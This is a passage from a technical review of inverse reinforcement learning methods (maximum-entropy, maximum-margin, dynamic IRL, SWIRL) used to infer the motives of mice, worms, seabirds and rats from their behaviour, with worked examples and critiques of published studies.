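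In their coding, the state was the current syllable and the action was the next one. They kept only the nine most common syllables, which gave nine states and nine actions, and merged consecutive repeats into a single step. This left 159 sequences of 300 steps. Merging focuses the model on changes from one syllable to another, but it discards elapsed time, so a second and a minute of grooming look identical. Dropping the rare syllables can also make two syllables appear consecutive when they were not. If a mouse sniffed, did something rare and then paused, the coded record shows it going straight from sniffing to pausing.

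In the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues predicted the mice's choices better when they let the reward depend on the previous place as well as the current one, but in the arena the same change made predictions worse. They suspected the coding, which left out time, so that two neighbouring steps could be a moment apart or much longer. But they also thought the result might mean that a mouse's next syllable depends only on its current one. The merged data cannot show which explanation is right. Testing them would require repeating the analysis with time left in, either by using steps of fixed length or by adding the duration of the current syllable to the state.

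### Maximum-entropy IRL

Once the data consist of states and actions, the observer can look for a reward function that makes the actions likely. The usual starting point is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2008 and 2010. It assumes that the agent receives, at each step, the reward of its current state plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of the policy π,

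H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over the available actions. It is 0 when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely.

The bonus allows for inconsistency in animals' choices. Without it, the best policy would nearly always pick a single action in each state, and one wrong turn would rule out every reward function under which that turn was a mistake. Rawat and Rust describe how economists justify a similar formula on the grounds that the observer sees only part of what the agent sees, so an agent with a good reason for every choice can still look random to the observer.

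The fit begins with a guess at the reward r(s) of each state, such as 0 everywhere. The observer then works out how good each action would be for an agent with those rewards:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over the states the action might lead to. In a maze, each action leads to one known state, so there is nothing to average. V(s) is the value of state s, including future bonuses.

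To find V, suppose that the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise Σ π(a)[Q(s,a) − log π(a)], which is the expected Q plus the entropy. At the maximum, Q(s,a) − log π(a) must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. That common amount is V(s), so π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Because the probabilities must sum to 1,

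V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

and therefore

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

where the sum in the last line runs over all the actions a′ available in s. This is soft-optimal choice. An action whose Q is 1 higher than another's is e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

The equations for Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts with arbitrary values and applies the two equations repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. Each pass reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ at 0.9, 44 passes are enough to remove 99% of the error, but with γ at 0.99 it can take 459.

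The observer then scores the guess by its log-likelihood, which is the sum of log π(a|s) over all the actions that the animal actually took. A score closer to zero means that the model gave those actions a higher probability. The last step is to adjust the rewards to improve the score. For one observed action a in state s, the effect of raising the reward at some place x is

∂ log π(a|s) / ∂r(x) = N(x | s,a) − N(x | s)

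where N(x | s,a) is the number of future visits to x, discounted by γ, that the model expects after that action, and N(x | s) is the number it expected before the animal chose. The fit therefore raises the reward at x if the animal's choices lead towards x more than the model expected, and lowers it if they lead there less. Then the observer solves for Q and V again with the new rewards and repeats the whole cycle until the score stops improving. As Rawat and Rust point out, this is the expensive part of the work, because every new guess is a new decision problem to solve.

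### A mouse with two places to be

Suppose a mouse chooses at each step whether to be in the cage or the maze next, and from either place it picks the maze 80% of the time. Let γ be 0.9, and let rewards depend only on which place the mouse is in.

Choosing the maze gives Q = r(s) + 0.9 V(maze), and choosing the cage gives Q = r(s) + 0.9 V(cage). The reward of the current place appears in both, so the odds of choosing the maze depend only on the difference between the two values. The mouse's odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so

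0.9 [V(maze) − V(cage)] = ln 4 = 1.386

The mouse has the same options in both places, so the two values can differ only by the reward it collects before it moves on. Hence

r(maze) − r(cage) = V(maze) − V(cage) = ln 4 / 0.9 = 1.54

The trial-and-error procedure reaches the same answer. With the cage fixed at 0, some guesses for the maze give these results:

| Reward guessed for the maze | Predicted choice of the maze | Average log-likelihood per choice |
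|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 1 | 71% | −0.521 |
| 1.54 | 80% | −0.500 |
| 2 | 86% | −0.513 |

The 1.54 measures the mouse's preference relative to the randomness in its own choices, and has no natural unit such as drops of water. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow note that a model of this kind needs no separate setting for randomness, because larger rewards already make the choices more consistent. If the mouse picked the maze 95% of the time, the difference would be 3.27. That could mean the mouse liked the maze about twice as much, or that it liked the maze the same amount and made fewer slips. Only the difference between the two places' rewards is meaningful, since rewards of 10 and 11.54 would produce exactly the same behaviour. The result also depends on γ, which the observer assumed.

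The cage has a reward of 0 but a value of 16.1. About 11 of that comes from the rewards of future steps in the maze and the other 5 from the entropy bonus.

Rewards on places alone cannot describe every mouse, even with only two places. Because r(s) drops out of the comparison, the model must predict the same probability of choosing each place whether the mouse is in the cage or the maze. Suppose a second mouse stays where it is 90% of the time. Half of its steps end in each place, so the best fit gives both places the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of staying, with a score of −0.693. A table of how often the mouse stays in or leaves each place would score −0.325. This problem is common with short time steps, because an animal sampled every second is usually where it was a second earlier.

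The syllable data have the same structure, because the mouse can go from any syllable to almost any other in one step. Ke and colleagues put rewards on pairs of syllables, such as going from sniffing to a pause, rather than on single syllables. This lets the prediction depend on the current syllable, but it needs 81 numbers instead of nine. After merging, a table of the mouse's habits needs only 63, so this kind of reward function is not a shorter description of the behaviour.

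### Maximum-margin and Bayesian versions

Ng and Russell's original method requires the animal to behave more consistently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives a modern version. The observed action in each state must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives every state the same reward, so the method picks one that puts a large margin between the observed action and the next best. A penalty on the total size of the rewards favours reward functions in which only a few states are rewarding.

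Unlike most other IRL methods, this maximum-margin version cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With methods that can, two laboratories could get different rewards from the same data. In a test on a simulated grid of 256 squares, Zhu and colleagues took under two seconds to recover rewards that closely resembled the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). The best action under the recovered rewards matched the true best action in 94% of the squares.

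However, the simulated agent's policy was optimal, and the method received the whole policy. With real demonstrations, margin methods do not handle demonstrators who make mistakes and cannot give the probability of a path, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. An observer who kept only the 80% mouse's most common choice could conclude that the maze is better, but would lose the information about how strong the preference was.

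Bayesian versions usually keep soft-optimal choice and add a prior, which states how plausible each reward function was before anyone saw the data:

P(r | choices) ∝ P(choices | r) × P(r)

The result is a range of rewards with a probability for each. If the observer had seen the mouse make only ten choices, eight of them for the maze, the estimate of 1.54 would have a standard error of roughly 0.9. After a thousand choices in the same proportion, the standard error would be about 0.09. The single best-fitting number would be 1.54 in both cases. Many fits that report only one answer still include a prior as a penalty. For example, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow penalise large rewards, which amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are near zero.

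### Worms in a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi and colleagues already knew that worms raised with plenty of food at a constant temperature later move towards that temperature, and that worms starved at it move away. They kept worms at 20°C and placed 80 to 150 at a time in the middle of a plate with a temperature gradient of 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. Fed worms gathered near 20°C on all three gradients.

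Their model includes momentum, which ordinary maximum-entropy IRL leaves out. A crawling worm tends to keep going the same way, so they first described where it would be a moment later if it just carried on with some random wobble. Calling that probability p(s′|s), they modelled the worm's actual movement as

π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp V(s′)

The worm collects rewards but incurs a penalty for departing from p, and the penalty grows as its movement becomes less like coasting. If p were the same for every option, the penalty would reduce to the entropy bonus plus a constant, so maximum-entropy IRL describes an agent with no momentum. The model also has no discount factor.

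This form makes the fit much easier. The researchers estimated V directly from the recorded movements, without solving a new decision problem for every guess, and then calculated the reward from it:

r(s) = V(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp V(s′)

Some combinations of T and dT were rare in the data, so the fit included a penalty on large differences in V between neighbouring states. On simulated data with a known answer, the penalty cut the error by 88%.

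In the fed worms, the map of V (plotted as exp V) peaked at a steady 20°C. A diagonal ridge through the peak showed that the worms favoured warming when below 20°C and cooling when above it. A second ridge showed that they also favoured a constant temperature, both at 20°C and at other temperatures, which fits the earlier observation that worms follow lines of equal temperature. The map for the starved worms had only the second ridge and was lower at 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures.

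Counting where the worms ended up would have shown that fed worms gather at 20°C and starved ones disperse, but not how they got there. A worm could reach 20°C by favouring temperatures closer to 20°C regardless of how the temperature was changing, or by switching abruptly between seeking warmth and seeking cold. The fitted map suggested that fed worms follow a smoother rule that combines the temperature with its rate of change, and that starved worms use the temperature alone.

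To check this, the researchers compared a model using both T and dT with one using T alone, and the first predicted held-out movements better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the current trend helps predict the next temperature of anything that keeps moving, whether or not it senses the trend. They also scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times while preserving how quickly the temperature varied, and the two ridges were stronger in the real data than chance would explain. The most convincing evidence came from worms without AFD neurons. These worms drifted towards the cold, and their map no longer depended on dT. Removing either AWC or ASI neurons instead made little difference.

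The worm study may not have needed rewards. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew their conclusions from V, which describes the worm's strategy, and made little use of the reward function they calculated from it. They did not compare the fit with a model of movement that had no rewards, and a regression of the worm's next movement on T and dT might have revealed the same diagonal pattern. They also propose that the diagonal ridge reflects use of a learned link between temperature and food, and that the other ridge reflects exploration for food elsewhere, but the fit does not test either idea.

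The fit also missed the worm's sharp turns. Worms alternate between long runs with gentle curves and brief, abrupt changes of direction. The runs supplied far more data points, so the fit captured the gentle turns but showed no relation between V and the rate of sharp turns. Anyone who codes behaviour in equal time steps faces this problem, because brief but important actions make up little of the record.

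### Seabirds and rats

Worms are convenient because one plate gives many tracks. Ecologists who follow wild animals have far less to work with, often a few dozen tracks at most according to *Improved Activity Forecasting* (2019). They cannot estimate a separate reward for every square of ocean from so few birds, so a common solution is to describe each place by a handful of features and write the reward as a weighted sum:

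r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

A feature f could be the distance from the coast or whether the square is over land, and the fit has to find only the weights θ. The University of Toronto slides list the need to choose features by hand as a limitation of the original maximum-entropy method. If a bird follows a feature missing from the list, it will appear to like whichever listed features are correlated with it.

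Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, applied IRL to GPS tracks of streaked shearwaters to predict the birds' most likely routes across gaps in the record. Such gaps occur when loggers fail or animals move out of sight. The researchers learned from the recorded tracks which features of the environment the birds preferred, used the resulting reward to fill the gaps, and reported advantages over ordinary interpolation. Ke and colleagues add that the estimated rewards indicated different preferred migration routes for males and females.

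The shearwater rewards therefore added to a map of the tracks by predicting where birds went in the gaps and by allowing the sexes to be compared by what they preferred along the way. But the observer knows both ends of a gap, so filling it well requires knowing how a bird travels between two points and reveals little about why it was travelling. *Improved Activity Forecasting* later made progress on the same practical problem, producing more realistic seabird tracks than earlier methods had. Ke and colleagues also cite a pigeon study in which Pinsler and colleagues used inferred rewards to reproduce flocking and to work out which birds led and which followed.

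Work on rats preceded the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first to use IRL on a freely behaving animal. The *FY2014 Annual Report* of a neural computation group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology lists a 2014 conference talk by Sezener, Uchibe and Doya on obtaining the reward functions of rats. According to Ke and colleagues, the study mapped the rewards of rats moving freely in a square area and showed how the map differed before and after training.

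Unlike a plain map of where the rats spent their time, a reward map can discount places that they only passed through. If the model distorts two maps from the same animals in the same way, for instance by ignoring a rat's tendency to follow walls, much of the distortion should cancel when the maps are compared. But training changes what a rat knows as well as what it wants. If the model assumes that the rat has full knowledge both before and after training, changes in behaviour caused by new knowledge will appear as changes in reward.

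### When one fixed reward is not enough

All these studies assumed that a single reward function governed an animal's behaviour throughout a recording. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow suggest that this assumption is one reason neuroscientists have made little use of IRL. A mouse's interest in water falls as it drinks, and its fatigue and curiosity also change over a night. Studies that pool animals also assume that all of them share one reward function. The simplest form of the model also requires that a place be worth the same however the animal got there. The labyrinth's water port did not meet this requirement, because it stayed dry for 90 seconds after each drink.

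When the assumption is badly wrong, the maximum-margin method can fail completely. Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction to reach water when it is thirsty, and right when it wants to go home. The method requires every observed action to be at least as good as the alternatives, so the two turns must be equally good. Zhu and colleagues warn that for an animal alternating between conflicting goals, the method is likely to infer a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless as a finding but easy to notice.

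A maximum-entropy fit can fail less visibly, because it returns a plausible compromise. In a long corridor with water at one end and a nest at the other, a mouse might walk all the way to the water, then all the way to the nest, and so on through the night. It passes each point in the middle equally often in both directions, so a model based only on the mouse's position can do no better than predict a 50% chance of each direction there. The fitted rewards may look sensible, with high values at both ends, but a mouse that followed the model would often turn round in the middle. It would continue in the same direction for four more steps only one time in 16, while the real mouse turns round only at the ends.

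Simulating the fitted model and comparing its paths with the real ones reveals problems that a map of rewards does not. The researcher can also fit the early and late parts of the recording separately. If the water port is worth much more in the first hour than in the last, a single reward value cannot describe both. Runs of bad predictions also suggest that a single value is inadequate, since random errors should be scattered.

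Another check is whether a model with several rewards predicts held-out choices better than a model with one. Ke and colleagues found that it did in both the labyrinth and the arena. Models with several rewards also outperformed the single-reward fit in their simulation of an agent that alternated between seeking water and going home.

None of these signs proves that the animal's motives changed. A mouse that was still learning the maze would also behave differently early and late, and so would one that knew the maze well but wanted water more as it got thirstier. In the second case, the researcher could keep a single reward function by adding thirst to the state, so that water had a high reward for a thirsty mouse and a low one for a mouse that had just drunk. But ten levels of thirst would turn the labyrinth's 127 states into 1,270, and by Rawat and Rust's general formula each pass of the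 calculation would take 100 times as many operations, unless the program took advantage of each place leading to only a few others. The researcher would also have to know in advance that thirst should be added, and how to measure it.

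## Fitting motives that change over time

A mouse's thirst, hunger and fatigue change over a night. A single reward function can represent these changes only if the researcher knows in advance to include all three in the state. The alternative is to let the reward function change over time and infer from the behaviour when it changed.

A model that lets rewards change over time has to limit how they change. If each of the labyrinth's 127 places could have a new reward every second, a 20-second trip would involve 2,540 unknown rewards, and some set of them could explain almost any path. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even fixed rewards are ambiguous, and that letting them vary can add ambiguity at every time step. It reduces this ambiguity by assuming either that the rewards switch as few times as possible or that they share a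 few components.

Some researchers who study animals assume that several motives act at once and drift in strength, while others assume that an animal has one motive at a time and switches abruptly between them.

### Weights that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow assumed drift. Their method, dynamic IRL, uses a few reward maps that stay fixed and gives each map a weight that changes with time:

rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

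Here u₁(s) is the reward that the first map assigns to place s, and α₁,ₜ is the weight of that map at time t. Suppose the water map is 1 at the port, the home map is 1 at the entrance, and both are 0 everywhere else. When the weights are 3 and 1, the total reward is 3 at the port and 1 at the entrance. If the weights drift to 1 and 3, the mouse now prefers the entrance, although neither map has changed. Fitting two maps over 20 time steps takes 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers instead of 127 × 20 = 2,540.

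The method also assumes that the weights change slowly, because thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with the time between decisions. Each weight follows a random walk:

αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

In the fitting, this assumption becomes a penalty of (αₖ,ₜ − αₖ,ₜ₋₁)²/2σ² for each step. A drop of 1 in a single step incurs ten times the total penalty of ten successive drops of 0.1. The fitted weights therefore change gradually unless an abrupt change fits the data much better. A larger σ reduces the penalty.

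At each time step, the model computes action values from the current rewards and assumes that the mouse chooses soft-optimally. It treats those rewards as permanent, so a modelled mouse heading for the water does not anticipate that it will soon want to go home.

Because the maps and the weights multiply each other, the researchers estimate them in turns. Starting from random values, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the observed actions more likely, while penalising large rewards. They then hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights, while penalising abrupt changes, and repeat both steps until the fit stops improving. In a test on 200 simulated paths across a 5-by-5 grid, this procedure closely recovered both the maps and the changing weights. The simulated agent followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test evaluated the fitting procedure, not whether mice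 behave this way.

### Dynamic IRL in the labyrinth

All the trips in a fit share one set of weights, so five seconds after a mouse enters the maze, the water map has the same weight on every trip by every mouse. The trips therefore have to follow a similar schedule. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow found such trips with a clustering program that compared trips by the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of places into the other. For the thirsty mice, this left 200 trips out of more than a thousand. It also removed roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse, which suited the researchers because they were not studying learning. They fitted the model to 160 trips and tested it on the other 40.

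Dynamic IRL needed only two reward maps to describe the thirsty mice's behaviour, one with a large reward at the water port and the other with a large reward at home. The water map's weight started high and fell while the home map's weight rose, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than water. Models with a fixed reward predicted the held-out trips much less accurately. In eight-step simulations, 191 of 200 simulated mice reached the port under dynamic IRL and none did under the fixed-reward models. Of the 200 real mice, 199 reached it.

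The timing suggests a simpler cause than the satiation and fatigue the researchers propose. The port is six moves from the entrance and the mice passed through roughly one place a second, so a mouse would reach the port after about six seconds. That is about when the inferred reward for home overtook the reward for water. Once the mouse drank, the port would stay dry for 90 seconds, so the mouse could have had no reason to stay even if it was as energetic as before.

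The home map also rises partly because of how the researchers divided the recording. Each trip begins when the mouse leaves its cage and ends when it returns, and the researchers padded the shorter trips with a little extra time at home. Any model whose rewards can vary within a trip would therefore assign home a higher reward towards the end.

The weights therefore describe changes over about 20 seconds, not over the night. If the mice became less thirsty during the seven hours, late trips would differ from early ones, but the model gives both the same weights. Fitting early and late trips separately would be a simple way to check for this.

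For the mice with water in their cage, the researchers fitted 207 similar trips. They again found a home map, and a new one they called "explore". The explore map made many places in the maze rewarding and home very unrewarding, and gave a particularly high reward to a place close to home. Its weight was positive at the start of a trip. The port, which did not exist for these mice, was worth about as much as the average place.

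### Motives that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assumed that a mouse follows one reward function at a time. After each step, the mouse either keeps it or switches to another, with fixed probabilities. This resembles the model of engaged and biased states in the wheel task, except that each hidden state has its own reward function instead of only a rule for choosing.

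Inverse Q-learning finds the rewards for each mode without solving a new decision problem for every guess at them. Suppose in one mode the mouse turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Under soft-optimal choice, the value of turning left must be ln 4, or 1.39, higher than the value of turning right. Subtracting the discounted value of the place each turn leads to gives the difference in immediate reward. Doing this for every action in every place produces a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly.

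This speed requires a reward function with a separate number for each action in each place. Rawat and Rust showed that such rewards can reproduce any table of habits, so accurate predictions within a mode are weak evidence that the mouse was pursuing a goal.

Zhu's group fitted the same clustered trips as Ashwood, Jha and Pillow. In the thirsty mice, they found a "thirsty" mode that led straight to the port and a "tired" mode that led back to the entrance. The mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the other way around. The model predicted held-out choices better than dynamic IRL did, and still did better after a penalty for using more parameters. Zhu's group concluded that a step function probably describes changes of motive better than a smooth curve.

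The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, because the two methods also differ in what they attach rewards to and how they calculate them. When Zhu's group compared the methods on a simulated grid, inverse Q-learning predicted better than dynamic IRL even when each used a single reward function, so switching between reward functions cannot explain that advantage.

The methods also differ in timing, as dynamic IRL uses one schedule for all trips while the switching model infers a separate schedule for each. The simulated agent sometimes changed its goal after running into a barrier, which could happen at different times on different runs. A shared schedule can capture only the average of those times. Raising σ, which permits more abrupt changes, may have made little difference to dynamic IRL because a sudden change in a shared schedule would come at the wrong time for most runs.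 The labyrinth results may likewise be stronger evidence for separate timing on each trip than for abrupt change.

Averages over many trips cannot show whether a mouse's motives change gradually or suddenly. When Zhu's group averaged the probability of the thirsty mode over all 200 trips, it fell gradually, even though their model allows only sudden switches. Single trips are more informative, because a mouse that wanted water and home about equally should often turn back on the way, whereas a mouse that switched goals should walk straight to one and then straight to the other.

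### SWIRL

In the model by Zhu's group, a thirsty mouse is as likely to switch modes halfway to the port as just after drinking. Ke and colleagues removed this restriction in SWIRL (switching IRL), where the chance of switching depends on the mouse's location. A mouse can therefore be more likely to stop seeking water when it is at the port than when it is elsewhere. The reward can also depend on both the previous and current location, so arriving at the port can have a different reward from staying there.

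The observer knows neither the modes nor the rewards, but knowing either would make the other easier to estimate. SWIRL therefore uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the modes and estimating the rewards. It starts with guesses at the rewards and the probabilities of switching between modes. In the expectation step, it calculates a policy for each mode and then the probability that the mouse was in each mode at each moment.

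Suppose a mouse turns left at each of two successive junctions with probability 0.9 in water mode and 0.2 in home mode, and both modes are equally likely at first. After one left turn, the probability of water mode is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the mouse has a 10% chance of changing mode before the next junction, the probability drops to 75%, and a second left turn raises it to 93%. The algorithm also uses later events to revise earlier estimates. If the mouse soon reached the port, water mode would become more likely at both junctions.

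The maximisation step then adjusts the rewards and the switching probabilities to fit the actions better, weighting each action by the probability of each mode. With the probabilities from before the backward correction, the second left turn would count as 0.93 of an observation for water mode and 0.07 for home mode. The algorithm then estimates the modes again using the new rewards. Ke's group needed 50 to 100 rounds, which took up to half an hour on a graphics processor.

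The researchers first tested SWIRL on a simulated agent that could get water only once per visit. The agent was rewarded for arriving at the water and for leaving it, but not for staying. Only the version with both additions recovered the rewards accurately. The versions in which switching did not depend on place were worse at identifying when the agent was seeking water and when it was going home. The full version still worked reasonably well after the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data. As in the test of dynamic IRL, the simulated agent behaved as the model assumed.

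For the labyrinth, Ke's group divided the recordings of the ten thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, where a step is a visit to a place. The total of 119,000 steps is about 30 times the number of decisions in the dynamic IRL fit. They did no clustering and did not give the model the location of the port or the exit. SWIRL found three modes, which they named water, home and explore. Stretches in water mode consistently ended at the port, and most stretches in home mode ended at or next to the maze's central junction. The simpler versions switched modes more often and produced "water" stretches that never reached the port.

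The label "home" is less certain than the label "water". The central junction is the way out, but a mouse also has to pass through it to cross from one half of the maze to the other. Some of the walks towards "home" may have been the first part of a trip to the other half.

### Rewards at the water port

The water map, scaled from 0 to 1, assigned 1.0 to a mouse arriving at the port from elsewhere, 0.7 to staying there and 0.9 to leaving. Ke and colleagues relate these values to the port's 90-second timer, which gives a mouse that has just drunk a reason to leave. A map that depended only on the mouse's current location would assign the port a single value, so it could not show these differences.

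The 0.9 could reflect that mice want water and know the port is dry, rather than that they enjoy leaving. A step in the model can last any length of time, so the model cannot represent how long a mouse has to wait, and it must represent the departure as a reward for departing. It also gives the full 1.0 to a mouse that comes back after a few steps, when the port may still be dry. If the state included the time since the last drink, a single reward for drinking might explain both the arrival and the departure. The 0.7 is the hardest of the three to interpret, because none of the model's four actions in the labyrinth is staying put.

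Versions of SWIRL that used the previous two or three places made even better predictions, although they divided the trajectories into nearly the same modes. Ke's group suggest that the mice relied on a longer history because they did not know the whole maze. A simple tendency to walk forwards could have a similar effect. When the reward depends on the previous place, the model can assign more reward to going on than to turning back, a preference that Rosenberg and colleagues described without using rewards.

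Switching models can also describe slow change. In the recordings of mice in an empty arena, SWIRL found five modes. Two of them strongly rewarded pausing and became more common towards the end, consistent with earlier reports that mice gradually slow down in the arena. The rewards in each mode stayed the same, but the share of time the mice spent in each mode changed. It could therefore be hard to distinguish a gradual change in a motive from a gradual change in how often that motive is active.

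### Continuous movement and learning

Both kinds of model need a list of separate states, such as places or syllables. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that real movements overlap. A mouse grooming its side may combine a general grooming movement with a turn of the body. The researchers instead describe behaviour as a changing mixture of motifs, which are reusable features of the animal's situation and action.

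The method first learns the motifs φ from what tends to follow each action in each state. It then finds the weights u that best explain the animal's choices:

Q(s,a) = φ₁(s,a)u₁ + φ₂(s,a)u₂ + …

The weights can differ between tasks or vary smoothly over time. They describe the policy, though, and an action can have a high Q only because of what comes later. To recover the reward, the researchers subtract the discounted future value:

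w = u − γ Σ V(s′) μ(s′) q(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The terms μ and q come from the first stage and connect the motifs to these next states. The weights w combine the same motifs into a reward function, r(s,a) = φ₁(s,a)w₁ + φ₂(s,a)w₂ + ….

This last step requires V for every possible state, which is feasible on a grid but not for a body with endless possible postures. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the recovered rewards only where states and actions were discrete. One check used a simulated grid with nine tasks, each rewarding movement towards a different location. The motifs the method learned there overlapped, and about seven uncorrelated patterns accounted for nearly all the variation in them. For a freely moving mouse, the method gives a smooth description of how the mixture of movements changes, but no reward function to explain the change.

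In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a framework that allows motives to either drift or switch. They found that mice catching crickets switched among a small set of objectives during a trial, and that the rewards inferred for mice learning a labyrinth with cues changed as learning progressed. In both cases, the models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that resembled the mice's real performance in key respects.

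Matching the model to the timescale makes sense because a hunt has distinct phases and learning usually takes many trials. The labyrinth result is harder to interpret as a change in motive because new knowledge can look like a new reward, as with the rats mapped before and after training.

### Data and failures

The three methods that researchers have applied to the labyrinth place different demands on the data and fail in different ways.

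| Method | How rewards change | Data from the thirsty mice | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Weights drift on a schedule that all trips share | 200 clustered trips of about 20 steps | Blurs changes that happen at different times on different trips |
| Multi-intention inverse Q-learning | Modes switch with fixed probabilities | The same 200 trips | Presents habits as rewards |
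| SWIRL | Modes switch with probabilities that depend on place | 238 unclustered trajectories of 500 steps | Presents waiting times or a forward bias as rewards |

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow say that dynamic IRL needs more than a hundred trajectories, because a single decision may give no information about which map is active. If the routes to two goals begin with the same turn, that turn does not help to tell the goals apart. Clustering gets more information from a small sample by comparing many versions of nearly the same trip. SWIRL does not need clustering but has more to estimate. The labyrinth allows 252 different moves between neighbouring places, so three modes with a reward for each move require 756 reward values, plus the switching probabilities.

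Clustering also determines which motives the fit can find. Rosenberg and colleagues classified most of the thirsty mice's time in the maze as exploration. Dynamic IRL found only water and home maps for these mice, but SWIRL found an explore mode in the same animals. Dynamic IRL most likely missed it because clustering had selected direct trips to the water and removed most of the wandering. The missing explore map is therefore weak evidence that the mice had no motive to explore.

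### What an "explore" map means

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow call their explore map an exciting finding, and there are good reasons to take it seriously. The mice left the cage even though it had food, water and bedding. This preference was not built into the model, which inferred that home was unattractive at the start of a trip and most of the maze attractive. If the mice had been indifferent to where they were, the map would have been flat and the model would have predicted random choices. Instead, it predicted held-out trips better than chance. The researchers claim only to characterise exploration, and leave it to future work to explain why the map looks as it does. "Explore" is a reasonable name if it only describes where the mice tended to go.

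It is less clear that the map represents a single motive. In SWIRL's explore mode, the high rewards are in areas other than the port and the central junction, as one would expect if the mode included all behaviour except walks to water or home. Rosenberg and colleagues defined exploring this way.

When Ke and colleagues allowed a fourth mode, SWIRL mainly split the explore mode into two modes with similar maps. If the explore mode had included a second distinct motive, such as a search for somewhere to sleep, the two maps should have looked different. The similarity could mean that there was only one motive, or that maps of places poorly describe what the mice were doing.

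The explore stretches tended to start at a junction or the port and go to dead ends. This could be inspection, or it could result from the maze's layout, since 64 of the 127 places are dead ends and a mouse that enters and keeps walking forwards will reach one after six moves. The high reward close to home in dynamic IRL's map is also ambiguous, because it may show that the mice wanted to get out of the cage and had no particular interest in what they would find.

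Zhu and colleagues also found an "exploring" mode in the mice with water in their cage. At each step, though, a mouse in this mode was more likely to switch to "tired" than to go on exploring, so the mode lasted fewer than two steps on average. A mouse cannot see much of the maze in two steps, and a motive for touring it would probably last longer.

The same group made a stronger case for exploration in a trained task. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse was doing well. In the mode called "exploration", the mouse switched sides from one trial to the next, whether or not it had just received water. This mode lasted only a few trials and appeared mainly after the water had moved, when trying the other side was useful. It was also more likely after the mouse had been following the rewards closely. In a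 separate "disengaged" mode, the mouse chose at random after an error. The timing supports the name "exploration", although the mouse was probably exploring to get water. In the labyrinth, no comparable event made exploring more useful at one moment than another.

A fixed map also misses the main feature of curiosity, because a corridor has the same reward on the tenth visit as on the first. SWIRL's memory of one previous place is too short to change that. Drifting weights can lower the reward of the whole explore map as a trip goes on, but they cannot lower it only for the corridor the mouse has just inspected.

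A behavioural mode that lasts for minutes is not necessarily a motive. Datta Lab's *Why is my mouse doing that?* (2026) describes a new version of MoSeq that uses movement to find behavioural states lasting from seconds to minutes, without inferring rewards. In the labyrinth, a researcher could test SWIRL's explore map by keeping the water and home modes but replacing that map with the four turning biases that Rosenberg and colleagues measured. If held-out predictions were just as good, the explore map would add nothing beyond the observation that mice tend to keep walking forwards.

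## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour, and what narrows them

An observer with unlimited data on a mouse would know exactly how often it took each action in each place, but still could not work out its rewards, because infinitely many reward functions produce the same choices. Some of these functions differ only trivially, but others imply opposite motives.

### Any value function fits

In maximum-entropy IRL, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q gives

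log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows π from the record and, by assumption, also knows γ and where each action leads. The agent's choices do not restrict V, so the observer can pick any number for V in each place and calculate the rewards from the formula. An agent with those rewards would have Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), so it would take each action with exactly the recorded probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that each V gives exactly one reward function that fits the behaviour, provided the agent takes every action at least sometimes. The logarithmic reward that Rawat and Rust used to fit any policy is the case where V is 0 everywhere.

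For example, a mouse might enter a maze 80% of the time when it is in its cage, and stay 60% of the time when it is in the maze. A reward that depends only on place cannot produce this behaviour, because it implies the same odds of choosing the maze from either place. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the choices in the cage require the maze to be worth ln(0.8/0.2)/0.9 = 1.54 more than the cage, but the choices in the maze require it to be worth only ln(0.6/0.4)/0.9 = 0.45 more.

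The reward must therefore depend on the action as well. The table gives two reward functions that fit, both with V = 0 in the cage.

| Action | Reward if V = 0 in the maze | Reward if V = 5 in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the maze | −0.22 | −4.72 |
| Stay in the cage | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Stay in the maze | −0.51 | −0.01 |
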